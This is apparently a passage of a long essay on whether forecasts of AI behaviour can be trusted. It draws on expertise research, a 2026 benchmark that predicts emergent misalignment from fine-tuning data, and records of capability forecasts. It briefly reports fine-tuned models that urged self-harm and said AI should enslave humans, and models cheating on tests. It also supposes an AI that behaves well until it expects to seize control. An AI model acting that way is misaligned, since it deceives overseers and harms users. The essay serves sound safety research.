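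He was pressing because people easily overestimate how much the data supports a theory that fits it elegantly, and people cleverer than either of them had made this mistake. He thought falsifiable predictions were about the only reliable protection. Yudkowsky answered that there are only two major data points for general optimisers (processes that can steer towards outcomes across many kinds of problem), natural selection and human beings, and that everyone has already seen both. He said people can either reason carefully about those two or profess great modesty while relying on some other, unstated theory. He said he would love to have a theory with detailed, confirmed advance predictions, but implied that this was wishful thinking.

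Yudkowsky also pointed to political superforecasters, who make well-calibrated predictions about much murkier matters, often without a clearly stated theory. He added that a person lost in a forest tries to work out which way is north, even without a tested theory of the forest. Ngo said he had never suggested that anyone should feel helpless. He thought the lack of successful predictions was a large warning sign, and that Yudkowsky was denying it was a warning at all. They moved on without agreeing.

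### How well the two arguments hold up

Yudkowsky is right that old facts can be strong evidence. The likelihood ratio of a fact depends on how probable the fact is under each theory, not on when people learned it. Astronomers had puzzled over an oddity in Mercury's orbit for more than half a century before Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity accounts for it, and physicists took this as powerful support. Other physicists could follow the derivation, and the theory had no adjustable part Einstein could have tuned to get the right figure. So Ngo goes too far if he means that only new predictions can protect people from fooling themselves.

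Yudkowsky's own examples are much weaker evidence than Mercury's orbit because both sides of the debate about AI catastrophe would expect them, not because they are old. People who expect a catastrophe and people who doubt it agree that humans want some things more than others. That fact is equally probable on both views, so its likelihood ratio is one and it can't favour either. The doubters dispute the step from "capable agents pursue outcomes" to "AI systems will do so in a way that humans can't survive".

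Successful advance predictions would help with that step because they test the person as well as the theory. Someone who repeatedly succeeds in using expected utility theory to predict cases she hasn't seen is probably deriving her predictions correctly. It is hard to tell with known cases, because she can let the answer guide the derivation without noticing.

Later that day, Ngo and Yudkowsky unintentionally showed how easily this happens while discussing how governments would react to AI. Yudkowsky had concluded from the COVID-19 pandemic that governments respond with astonishing incompetence, citing American regulators' ban on hospitals using their own tests. Ngo suggested that someone could equally conclude that governments will restrict new technologies at colossal expense to avoid even a small risk of great harm. He wasn't endorsing this conclusion, but wanted to show that Yudkowsky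 was choosing the pessimistic reading. When Ngo asked what could have led anyone to forecast the lockdowns, Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't forecast them or even realised they were an option. Each lesson fits part of what happened in the pandemic, but they lead to opposite forecasts about AI.

A sound theory can also turn out to be irrelevant. Around 2008, in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that AI could become very powerful by improving itself, which was a forecast of capability rather than behaviour. He told Ngo that events had not refuted this argument, but that developers had got powerful systems sooner by a more boring method, using enormous amounts of computing power. Ngo replied that a forecast based on a theory therefore needs an extra premise, that nothing else will make the theory irrelevant. Yudkowsky agreed and said people should learn to state such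 premises out loud. The exchange thus produced at least one premise that a listener can consider without being able to judge expected utility theory.

The theory can also go beyond obvious predictions. An obvious one is that a bacterium able to turn one chemical into another and back won't waste energy by running both reactions at full speed at once. Biochemists already knew that cells mostly avoid this, which illustrates Yudkowsky's complaint. But the same logic should apply to a cell's whole chemistry, so it should be possible to assign every chemical a value such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. This could be tested, and a success would support the theory, although it would reveal little about AI.

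AI itself also offers far more to observe than it did in 2021. Anyone who thinks the theory supports forecasts about AI behaviour can use it to predict what next year's models will do, and write the prediction down. Yudkowsky might object that next year's models will not be the kind of optimiser he has in mind. A listener can then ask which models would be of that kind, and what they would do while people could still study them safely.

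The comparison with superforecasters doesn't help a listener much. People trust a superforecaster who has no theory because somebody has scored many of her forecasts. Jotto999 (2022), in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, criticised Yudkowsky for implying that he had a great record when he had hardly any scored forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who thought Yudkowsky's views on AI had held up well, replied that Yudkowsky hadn't claimed a great record, but agreed that he "barely has any track record to speak of". Kokotajlo considered his own forecasts about advanced AI better than the typical ones on the forecasting site Metaculus, but still thought it reasonable for outsiders to trust Metaculus over him or Yudkowsky. Another commenter, Zack Davis, warned against asking in hindsight whose worldview the events fit better, because people can rationalise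 the answer almost as easily as they rationalised their worldview in the first place.

Even a real superforecaster could not rely on her record here because, as Sempere points out, people can't go through many rounds of predicting, checking and improving on questions that take years to resolve. But superforecasters can explain a forecast without having a general theory, and they give more reasons than Yudkowsky's remark suggests. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months in the 2022 tournament on extinction, which encouraged persuasive written rationales as well as accuracy.

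The comparison does support the more modest claim that someone without a tested theory can still form beliefs but should hold them less confidently. Yudkowsky said he adjusts his confidence this way. But two hours earlier he had put the chance that unexpected good luck would save humanity below 10%, largely because he thought people were unprepared to take advantage of it. That estimate still seems very confident for someone making such an adjustment.

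### When explaining a judgement makes it worse

Asking forecasters to explain a hunch might make their judgement worse. In 1990, Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Half of them then wrote a description of the robber, while the others did an unrelated writing task. When everyone tried to pick the robber out of a line-up, those who had described him did about 25% worse. Psychologists call this verbal overshadowing. Recognising faces is Polanyi's classic example of tacit knowledge, so a forecaster with tacit knowledge of training data might also judge less well after trying to put it into words.

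The effect turned out to be smaller and to depend on timing. A 2001 meta-analysis estimated it at about 12%, which may be too high because the studies were small and positive results were more likely to be published. Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues (2014), in *Registered replication report*, repeated the experiment in 31 laboratories using the original video. By mistake, they had people describe the robber immediately after the video and then do a crossword for 20 minutes before the line-up. The effect was only 4%. When 22 of the laboratories repeated the experiment with the crossword first, so that the description came just before the line-up, the effect was 16%.

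Timothy Wilson and Schooler reported a similar effect on preferences in 1991. As The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* recounts, people tasted five strawberry jams, and half the participants wrote down why they liked or disliked each one before rating them. JoVE's *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making* reports that the people who gave no reasons rated the jams much as experts did, while those who gave reasons agreed with the experts much less. The researchers suggested that looking for reasons had drawn people's attention to noticeable but irrelevant features. However, someone who disagrees with experts about jam may not be mistaken.

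Predicting sports results is closer to predicting AI behaviour. The book chapter *Basketball Knowledge Considered Harmful* describes an experiment by Halberstadt and Levine (1999) in which self-described basketball experts predicted games in the American college tournament. Those who listed three reasons for each prediction were right 65.2% of the time, compared with 70.4% for those told to go with their gut. Halberstadt and Levine suggested that thinking about reasons might bring specific facts to mind and lead people to neglect base rates, such as a team's past performance. Both groups would have done better copying the betting market, which was right 78.1% of the time.

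People may also become more confident as they become less accurate. Wilson and LaFleur found this in *Knowing What You'll Do* (1995), when they asked people to analyse their reasons for acting in a certain way and then predict whether they would act that way.

The harm seems to depend on the task. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) mention that people were worse at solving insight problems, which call for a sudden realisation, when they tried to put their solutions into words. Mcmackin and Slovic (2000), in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, found that giving reasons made people's judgements worse on an intuitive task but better on an analytic one. Predicting the effects of a training run probably involves both kinds of task, since spotting something odd in the data is intuitive and working out how often such data has caused trouble is analytic.

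These results don't show that forecasters should avoid thinking. *Are complex decisions better left to the unconscious?* reports four experiments that found no support for a stronger claim by some psychologists, that people make better complex decisions after a period of distraction, when they can think only unconsciously. Dewey's *Balancing the evidential scales for the mental unconscious* reviews a book in which the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks argue that much of the evidence for unconscious judgement fails to replicate.

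Asking overconfident forecasters to explain their predictions may not make them more modest. Fernbach and colleagues (2013) reported that people took less extreme political positions after trying to explain how a policy would work. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, tried three times to reproduce this and failed.

As a simple precaution, the forecaster can write down her number before anyone asks why, then give her reasons, and then give a second number. Once enough of her forecasts have been scored, she can tell which number to use. Even if her second number is usually worse, her colleague still has the reasons and can check them against the data.

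### Predicting misalignment one factor at a time

The best evidence for spelling out reasons comes from the benchmark that Chen and colleagues published in September 2026. Its forecasters were AI systems, so the results show the benefit of splitting up a question, but not whether people can put their tacit knowledge into words.

The benchmark's questions about fine-tuning covered 17 models, 32 datasets of 1,000 examples each and 16 types of failure. For the final test, Chen and colleagues held back the five most capable models and nine of the datasets, so that the forecasting method had to predict results for stronger models and unfamiliar data. The failure emerged in 95 of the 426 test cases.

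They first put the questions directly to 17 leading AI models. They gave each model a definition of the failure, sample test questions, a description of the model to be trained and 100 training examples, and had it answer with only a probability. The forecasts were scored by AUROC, which takes pairs of cases, one with the failure and one without, and measures how often the forecaster gives the case with the failure the higher probability. The models scored between 0.48 and 0.65, and guessing would score 0.5.

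The alternative method uses four factors, all of which a developer can measure before the training run:

| Factor | How the method measures it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of the failure | How often it emerged in earlier runs with other models and datasets | +0.96 |
| Push towards this failure | An AI model's rating of how coherently the data encourages it | −0.50 |
| Broadest push | The highest such rating for any of the 16 failures | +2.40 |
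| Prior tendency | How often the untrained model already picks the bad answer | −0.19 |

To get the ratings, one AI model samples 100 to 200 of the training examples and writes a short report on any bad patterns. A second model reads the report and gives a score from 0 to 100. Chen and colleagues include the broadest push because data that causes one kind of bad behaviour usually causes several.

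A logistic regression, a standard statistical formula for turning such measurements into a probability *p*, then combines them:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = −1.97 + the sum of each factor × its weight

Each factor counts as zero when average and as one when a standard deviation above average. A case that is average in every respect gets a probability of about 12%. If the data scores one standard deviation higher on both ratings, the probability rises to 48%. The two ratings are so closely correlated (0.97) that the negative weight on the specific push is weak evidence that data encouraging deception makes deception less likely. Chen and colleagues found that they could drop the specific rating without hurting the forecasts.

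The method reached an AUROC of 0.80 and a Brier score of 0.134. A forecaster who always predicted 22% would have a Brier score of about 0.17 (0.22 × 0.78), so the method's average squared error was a little under a quarter lower, a useful but modest improvement.

| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 22% | 0.50 | 0.173 |
| Base rate of each failure only | 0.713 | 0.153 |
| Base rate and prior tendency, without reading the data | 0.736 | 0.148 |
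| All four factors, combined by the formula | 0.801 | 0.134 |
| All four factors, combined by an AI model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0.785 | 0.206 |

Much of the gain comes from information that the directly questioned models did not have. Forecasts based only on how often each failure occurred in earlier fine-tuning runs beat all 17 of those models. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of giving reasons.

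Reading the data also helped, particularly with the fine-tuning researcher's question of whether a given dataset will cause a given failure. The base rate for a single type of failure is the same for every dataset, so it can't rank the datasets by itself. Adding the model's prior tendency raised the AUROC within each type of failure to 0.70, and adding the ratings of the data raised it to about 0.80.

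The last row shows how much the formula contributed. With the same four factors in its prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the formula did, but its probabilities were so poorly calibrated that predicting 22% for every case would have got a better Brier score. A human forecaster could also identify the right factors and rank the cases correctly, but still give poorly calibrated probabilities.

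The open model that forecast worse after training on written reasoning had written its own training examples. Chen and colleagues kept those that ended in a reasonably good forecast. Because the model usually predicted that nothing would go wrong, this filter kept examples for 87% of the cases without a failure but only 34% of the cases with one. Failures therefore made up 12% of the training examples, when they should have made up about a quarter. The model may simply have learned to expect too few failures.

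The study used only small datasets, and its method depends mainly on how hazardous a dataset is and little on which model will be trained on it.

### Formulas and experts since Meehl

A simple formula often makes better use of information than an expert does. Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about 20 studies that compared the two on questions such as which students would do well and which prisoners would reoffend. In nearly all of them, the formula did as well as the expert or better. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) examined 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Experts often did equally well, but they were substantially better in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

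Formulas can also bring out reasons an expert can't state. Lewis Goldberg, in *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), studied 29 clinicians who had used personality test scores to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he fitted a formula that predicted their judgements from the test scores. Most of the formulas diagnosed the patients more accurately than the clinicians they imitated, probably because a formula applies the same weights every time, while a person gets tired or distracted. The fine-tuning researcher's colleagues could ask her for probabilities on a hundred varied datasets and fit a formula to her answers. The weights would show what she was responding to, and the formula might forecast better than she does.

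The exact weights often matter less than one might expect. Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models* (1979) that formulas often beat experts even when every factor has the same weight. Experts contribute by knowing which factors to look at and whether each one makes the outcome more or less likely, so it is worth asking the researcher for her factors even if she has no idea how to combine them.

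Meehl did allow for exceptions. If a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg, anyone sensible who knows about the leg would ignore the formula. A forecaster with a strong hunch may feel that she has found such an exception, and occasionally she will be right. But Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions and end up less accurate than if they had always followed it.

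All these formulas depend on past cases with known outcomes. There are thousands of such cases for fine-tuning but none for an AI takeover, so a forecaster who lists the factors behind a takeover prediction can't use past outcomes to weight them, or even to check whether each one makes a takeover more or less likely.

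## Checking whether the forecaster could have learned the skill

People need past cases to learn from, just as formulas need past cases to be fitted to. A forecaster who can't give reasons may still have a skill, but she must have acquired it somehow, and a listener can ask how.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about when to trust experts. Kahneman had spent much of his career running experiments in which people's intuitions went wrong, while Klein, who helped develop the interviews about difficult cases, had long studied people whose intuitions went right, such as fire commanders. They reported in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that they mostly agreed.

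### Regular surroundings and practice with feedback

Kahneman and Klein think intuitive skill has two requirements. The environment must be regular enough that what a person can notice now is reliably connected with what happens later. The person must also have had plenty of practice there, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those connections.

Their account of intuition comes from Herbert Simon, who held that it is simply recognition. A cue in the situation brings back a memory, and the memory contains the answer. By one estimate, chess masters can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which take about ten years of serious play to learn. Klein found that fire commanders usually thought of only one plan, though he had expected them to choose between two. They imagined carrying out the plan, and if it seemed likely to work, they did it.

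As Polanyi's example of faces suggests, a forecaster's inability to explain a judgement doesn't count against it. But the cues behind it must exist, even if she can't name them. The neonatal nurses' cues did exist, and nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings. A few of the cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

Stock traders, by contrast, probably have nothing for their intuition to recognise, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Kahneman and Klein say much the same about long-term political forecasts, on which Tetlock found that experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. They blame the task rather than the experts, arguing that no one could have predicted the 20th century when so much of it depended on whether the embryos that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao were male or female. Shorter-term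 political forecasting can work, since superforecasters later did well on questions that mostly settled within about a year.

A regular environment can still involve a lot of chance. Good poker players lose many hands, but they learn which bets pay off over time.

Forecasters can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands, so he gave them the disease himself. Each new case must have made him more confident in his intuition.

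### Why confidence is a poor guide

As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt that he got to know each candidate and could tell how well that candidate would do in combat. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as strongly that he understood the next candidate.

Confidence often depends on how well the information fits together rather than on how good it is. Suppose the fine-tuning researcher reads a hundred training examples that all have the same flaw. She may feel surer of her prediction with each one, but if a single template produced them all, the last 99 add very little evidence.

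A wrong intuition can also feel exactly like a right one. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, most people immediately think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. About half the students tested at MIT, Princeton and Harvard got this wrong, although the answer takes only a moment to check.

Experts who usually find out when they are wrong, such as weather forecasters and engineers, tend to know their limits and refuse questions outside their field. But people without the skill don't know they lack it, so a confident answer could come from someone with the skill or someone without it.

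### Which features of a task help experts

In 1992, the psychologist James Shanteau reviewed studies of experts in many occupations. Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and insurance analysts performed well, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists, because people can be expert at one part of a job but not another. For example, an auditor may be good at checking how much customers owe but much worse at spotting fraud.

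Shanteau therefore looked for features of the task. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, combine his findings with those of Kahneman and Klein. Experts tend to do better when they judge things rather than behaviour, agree on what they are looking at, can analyse it objectively, and work on predictable problems where people expect some errors. All predictions of AI behaviour are at a disadvantage on the first of these. Other features distinguish between the three kinds of prediction:

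| Feature that helps experts | Planned fine-tuning run | Conduct in deployment | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they judge stays the same | Yes, during the run | No, models and users change | No |
| The task repeats | Often | With each new model | Never so far |
| They get feedback | Within days | Partly, and mostly inside the company | None |
| They can split the problem into parts | Yes | Yes | Yes, but can't check all the parts |
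| They have tested decision aids | Yes | Some | No |

A researcher who runs many fine-tuning experiments is in the best position to learn the skill. The four-factor method of Chen and colleagues could tell many dangerous runs from safe ones, so there are cues she could learn to use. But the cues are fairly weak, and Kahneman and Klein think formulas tend to beat people when cues are weak, partly because statistics can detect patterns that people can't notice. Her hunch may well be better than a newcomer's but worse than the formula's prediction.

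She also needs the right kind of feedback. If her team cancels every run she warns about, she never discovers which would have been fine. If it tests for deception only in the runs she warns about, she never learns about the failures she missed. Worse, if colleagues search harder for deception where she has predicted it, they will find more of it there, and she will be much like the physician with the unwashed hands. Her listener should therefore ask how many of her past runs the team tested in the same way, whatever she had predicted. If there were 40 and about 22% went bad, as in the benchmark, she has had only about nine failures to learn from.

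People who predict how a model will behave in public use get less feedback. Staff at the company can compare predicted rates of misconduct with real ones, but outsiders mostly see the cases that users complain about. When nobody notices misconduct, the forecaster learns nothing from it, or even gets the impression that the model is safe.

New models can also make a forecaster's experience obsolete. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network as its hardest hacking test, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, although the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The institute tests leading models regularly and sees the results, so it had about as good a chance to learn as anyone. Its forecast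 was about capability, and behaviour may change less abruptly, but a forecaster who learned from last year's models shouldn't assume that it will.

Nobody has had feedback on their intuitions about an AI takeover. That is as much a reason to doubt someone who simply feels that a takeover won't happen as it is to doubt Christiano's intuition. A listener can still judge his arguments separately, but without that feedback she has little reason to trust his sense of how much risk they imply.

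### Whether skill on near questions carries over to far ones

A forecaster might reply that she has correctly predicted many smaller events of the kind that would make up a takeover. Models would have to hack computers, hide what they were doing and get round restrictions, and researchers already study all of these. Armstrong and Sotala similarly encourage experts to split up a hard problem and practise on related tasks that do provide feedback.

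Kahneman and Klein caution that professionals can be skilled at some tasks in their field and not at others. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. Financial analysts may be able to tell which companies will succeed without being able to tell which shares are underpriced. Kahneman worries especially about professionals who get plenty of feedback on short-term judgements and very little on long-term ones, because success with short-term judgements makes them overconfident about long-term ones. In a survey of research on expertise, Stuart Armstrong similarly warns that the kind of recognition Klein studied doesn't transfer to very different situations, even when they look formally alike.

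Listeners can make a related mistake. Kahneman and Klein ask readers to guess the university grades of Julie, who could read fluently at the age of four. Most people think of grades about as impressive as her early reading, but the two are only weakly related, so the best guess is much closer to average. The same applies to a forecaster with an excellent record on near questions. If *r* is the correlation between people's skill on near and far questions, and the relationship is roughly a straight line, then

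expected far skill = *r* × near skill

where both skills are measured in standard deviations above the average forecaster. Someone two standard deviations above average on near questions is better than about 98% of forecasters. If *r* were 0.3, a listener should expect her to be only 0.6 standard deviations above average on far questions, or better than about 73%. If *r* were zero, her near record would tell the listener nothing about her far forecasts.

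Researchers could estimate *r* for moderate distances by asking one group of people about fine-tuning runs that finish next week, models due in six months and incidents over the next two years, then checking whether the same members did best each time. If *r* stayed high as the questions became more distant, that would be good evidence for the reply, but if it fell close to zero within two years, that would be strong evidence against it.

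Armstrong describes Roger Cooke's method for combining experts' forecasts about a dangerous volcano, which assumes that skill on past cases carries over to new ones. Cooke suggested first testing the experts on earlier incidents with known outcomes, then giving more weight to those who did well. Some versions score different abilities separately, because one expert may be good at predicting whether a volcano will erupt and another at predicting how destructive the eruption will be. This seems sensible for volcanoes because the test cases are similar events, but there are no earlier AI takeovers on which to test forecasters.

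How far skill carries over also depends on how a takeover would happen. If it grew out of failures that researchers already see, such as cheating on tests, people who are good at predicting those failures might see it coming. But an AI might behave well until it expected to succeed at taking control. Experience with weaker models would then give a forecaster few useful cues. It could even be misleading, because the forecaster would have seen people place more trust in well-behaved models without anything going wrong. We can't tell from a good record on near questions which kind of takeover to expect.

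### Ninety-five predictions and a spreadsheet error

Armstrong and Sotala tried to check experts' skill using published forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive, not of how it would behave. Out of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 gave a usable date. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, for instance by taking the midpoint of a range.

Armstrong and Sotala counted 62 predictions by experts and 33 by non-experts. 34% of the expert predictions and 39% of the non-expert ones expected AI in 16 to 25 years, and the overall pattern of dates looked almost identical in the two groups. They concluded that there seemed to be no such thing as an expert on when AI would arrive.

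In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) pointed out that Armstrong and Sotala's dataset had no column showing who was an expert. They had apparently used a column headed "expert authority", which recorded how someone had reached a prediction. That label seems to have covered experts who gave an intuition without further justification and non-experts who relied on what experts said. Experts who gave models or arguments therefore ended up among the "non-experts". Five people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

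The study had thus accidentally come close to comparing intuitive predictions with reasoned ones, and had found little difference. Grace doesn't think this shows much, because whether people mention their reasons on a particular occasion may be fairly random. Kurzweil's date hardly changes whether or not he mentions trends in computer hardware. The groups were also mixed up in other ways, so the result is poor evidence that reasons make no difference.

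Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the forecaster's occupation:

| Group | Expected AI in 10–25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups' predictions now seem to differ, although Armstrong calls the data "incredibly sparse". People who worked on human-level AI expected it soonest, perhaps because they knew more or because optimists choose to work on it.

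The claim that experts and non-experts were indistinguishable no longer holds. The forecasters still disagreed widely, because predictions 50 years apart were common however one labels the forecasters, and those predictions can't all be nearly right. Every group except "everyone else" still preferred dates 10 to 25 years away. The argument that the task gives forecasters little chance to learn is unaffected, because it never depended on the spreadsheet. Neither version of the comparison measured accuracy, so even if experts and non-experts had given the same spread of dates, the experts could still have been closer to the truth.

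### When experts agree

Agreement among experts doesn't show that they are probably right. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark for judging research proposals, illustrates the problem. It tests whether AI models can tell which AI safety research is worth doing. There was no outside measure of the right answer, so it uses the preferences of experienced researchers instead.

Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience were recruited. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

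When choosing between two proposals, two researchers initially agreed only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Some disagreements came from misreading a proposal, but more came from different expectations about how a technique would work or how future AIs would behave. Discussion in pairs didn't help by itself, since agreement with researchers outside the pair was 49% afterwards. Agreement rose to 68% only for judgements that researchers were strongly confident in after discussion.

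Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from these confident judgements. They kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, and used no proposal in more than ten pairs. That left 92 pairs, with the researcher's preference as the correct answer. To estimate how well people would do, they used scores from other researchers who had not discussed those proposals with that researcher. These scores agreed with the researcher's preference 77% of the time. A more common comparison gave 83%, but covered only 50 of the pairs.

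The 77% measures agreement between experts on cases selected to produce agreement. To see how little this reveals about accuracy, suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better. When two judges disagree, exactly one of them is right. When they agree, they are both right or both wrong. If they agree on a share *A* of the pairs and are right about a fraction *x* of those, their average accuracy is

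*A* × *x* + (1 − *A*)/2

With 77% agreement, average accuracy could be anywhere from 11.5% to 88.5%. With 53% agreement, it could be no higher than 76.5%. Disagreement therefore limits how accurate a group of experts can be, but experts can agree and still be wrong.

Agreement among judges means more if they worked separately from different evidence, because they are then unlikely to share a mistake. *TASTE*'s ten judges all came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, and had probably read many of the same papers. They also had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, which a commenter on *TASTE* thought was too little to form a considered opinion.

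The same problem makes the models' results hard to interpret. They matched the researchers' preferences between 41% and 60% of the time, and only the best, Anthropic's Fable 5, did better than chance. The scores were low partly because the models gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered the question it was written for, which the researchers had been told not to focus on. On the 74 pairs whose two proposals were written for different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%.

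Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues note that both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, luck can move a score up or down by about ten percentage points. A low score might also mean either that a model judges research badly or that it judges differently from ten particular people, and the benchmark can't distinguish these two explanations.

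Testing judgements against results could help distinguish between the two explanations. Baig and colleagues cite other work that measures research judgement by how later experiments turn out.

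## What the record of predictions about AI shows

Before an experiment, researchers seldom write down how they expect an AI system to behave, so the record of such predictions is short. Forecasts of what AI will be able to do have a longer record, but they test a different kind of judgement.

### Experts did not expect emergent misalignment

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment in models they had fine-tuned on data such as code with security holes. A follow-up study, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, mentions models that encouraged users to harm themselves and said that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues had surveyed experts before publishing, and according to the follow-up, the responses showed that the effect was "highly unexpected".

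It would have been a mistake to take the experts' lack of concern about such data as a sign of safety. But the survey is a poor measure of how well experts predict, because nobody can score "highly unexpected" without a number.

Researchers are also more likely to publish results that seem surprising. Suppose teams run 1,000 experiments, each with a 2% chance of a bizarre result. About 20 will be bizarre, and experts surveyed about any of those 20 will say they were surprised, even if they would have correctly given that result a 2% chance beforehand.

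A fair test needs questions that weren't chosen for their surprising answers. The benchmark of Chen and colleagues would be suitable, but they tested only AI forecasters on it. Giving a few hundred of its questions to human safety researchers would take few resources and would reveal much more than the survey did.

### Choosing between two research ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked human researchers to predict which of two competing methods from a conference paper did better on more of the paper's benchmarks. The researchers saw descriptions of the methods, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training, with the results removed. Some of the questions concern behaviour, but most are about how well a method performs.

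Twenty-five researchers took part, five for each of five topics, and 68% of them had published on their topic. They judged 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes on each. Their majority vote was right for 22 pairs, or 48.9%, which is no better than tossing a coin.

Each researcher's answer matched the majority 75% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to the agreement between reviewers at a major conference. But each person's own vote counts towards the majority, which inflates the figure. Five people tossing coins would match their majority about 69% of the time.

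Wen and colleagues also report a score of 60% for the best researcher on each topic, as a ceiling on human performance. However, they identified the best researchers from their scores on the same pairs. With about nine pairs per topic, the highest scorer among five people guessing at random would average nearly 70%, so the 60% is not evidence that some of the researchers were especially good at the task.

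Forty-five pairs is a small sample. A majority vote with a true accuracy of 60% would score this low about one time in twelve. The researchers were also judging other people's ideas from summaries, and someone predicting the outcome of her own lab's experiment may know much more.

Even so, the descriptions contained clues that the researchers missed. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. This system got 29 of the 45 pairs right (64.4%). Its lead of seven pairs over the researchers could be luck, but it also scored 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs, which is too high to be luck. Every pair included at least one idea published after the model's training data ended, so it couldn't have remembered the comparison. The researchers may have been too impressed by mathematics. On pairs where the more mathematically complex idea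 had lost, they often chose that idea, while the system mostly didn't.

GPT-4.1 scored only about 52% before the fine-tuning, so it had to learn the skill from outcomes. After training to write out its reasoning before answering, it scored 48%. Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern with their open model, and both teams suspect that the reasoning they trained on was poor.

The system has been tested less on unpublished ideas. It was right in 21 of 33 comparisons between a new idea and an existing method, which is too few comparisons to rule out luck. Even this small test required researchers to spend an average of 103 hours trying out each idea.

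*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) took its outcomes from public leaderboards and found that small fine-tuned models predicted them at least as well as leading general models. The study covers only natural language processing, and the leaderboards may contain errors, but it supports the view that a forecaster can learn this task from enough past results.

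### Capability forecasts were mostly too slow

Forecasts of AI capabilities are easier to check, because benchmarks produce clear answers on known dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares several groups' forecasts with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

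Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that listeners should have expected anything promised within six months to take six to 18 months.

Some of the forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which Todd joined in August 2025. In the table, FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a programming test. The time horizon is the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a person.

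| Capability or its use | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | AI reached it in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
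| Solving a famous open mathematics problem | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel about both benchmarks, so the typical forecasts were even further off. The 2054 date, from a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, was about 28 years too late. Todd had put the chance of such a result by December 2027 at 7%.

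The 2022 tournament on extinction showed the same tendency. AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%.

Todd traces his errors to two causes. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. If a score has just doubled from 2% to 4%, the same amount of progress would take it from 10% to 20%, but he tended to expect 12%.

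His choice of questions probably makes forecasters look worse than they are. Better models raise scores in mathematics and programming at the same time, so several misses on such questions may be little more evidence of poor forecasting than one. Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, so including more questions about the economy would have improved their record.

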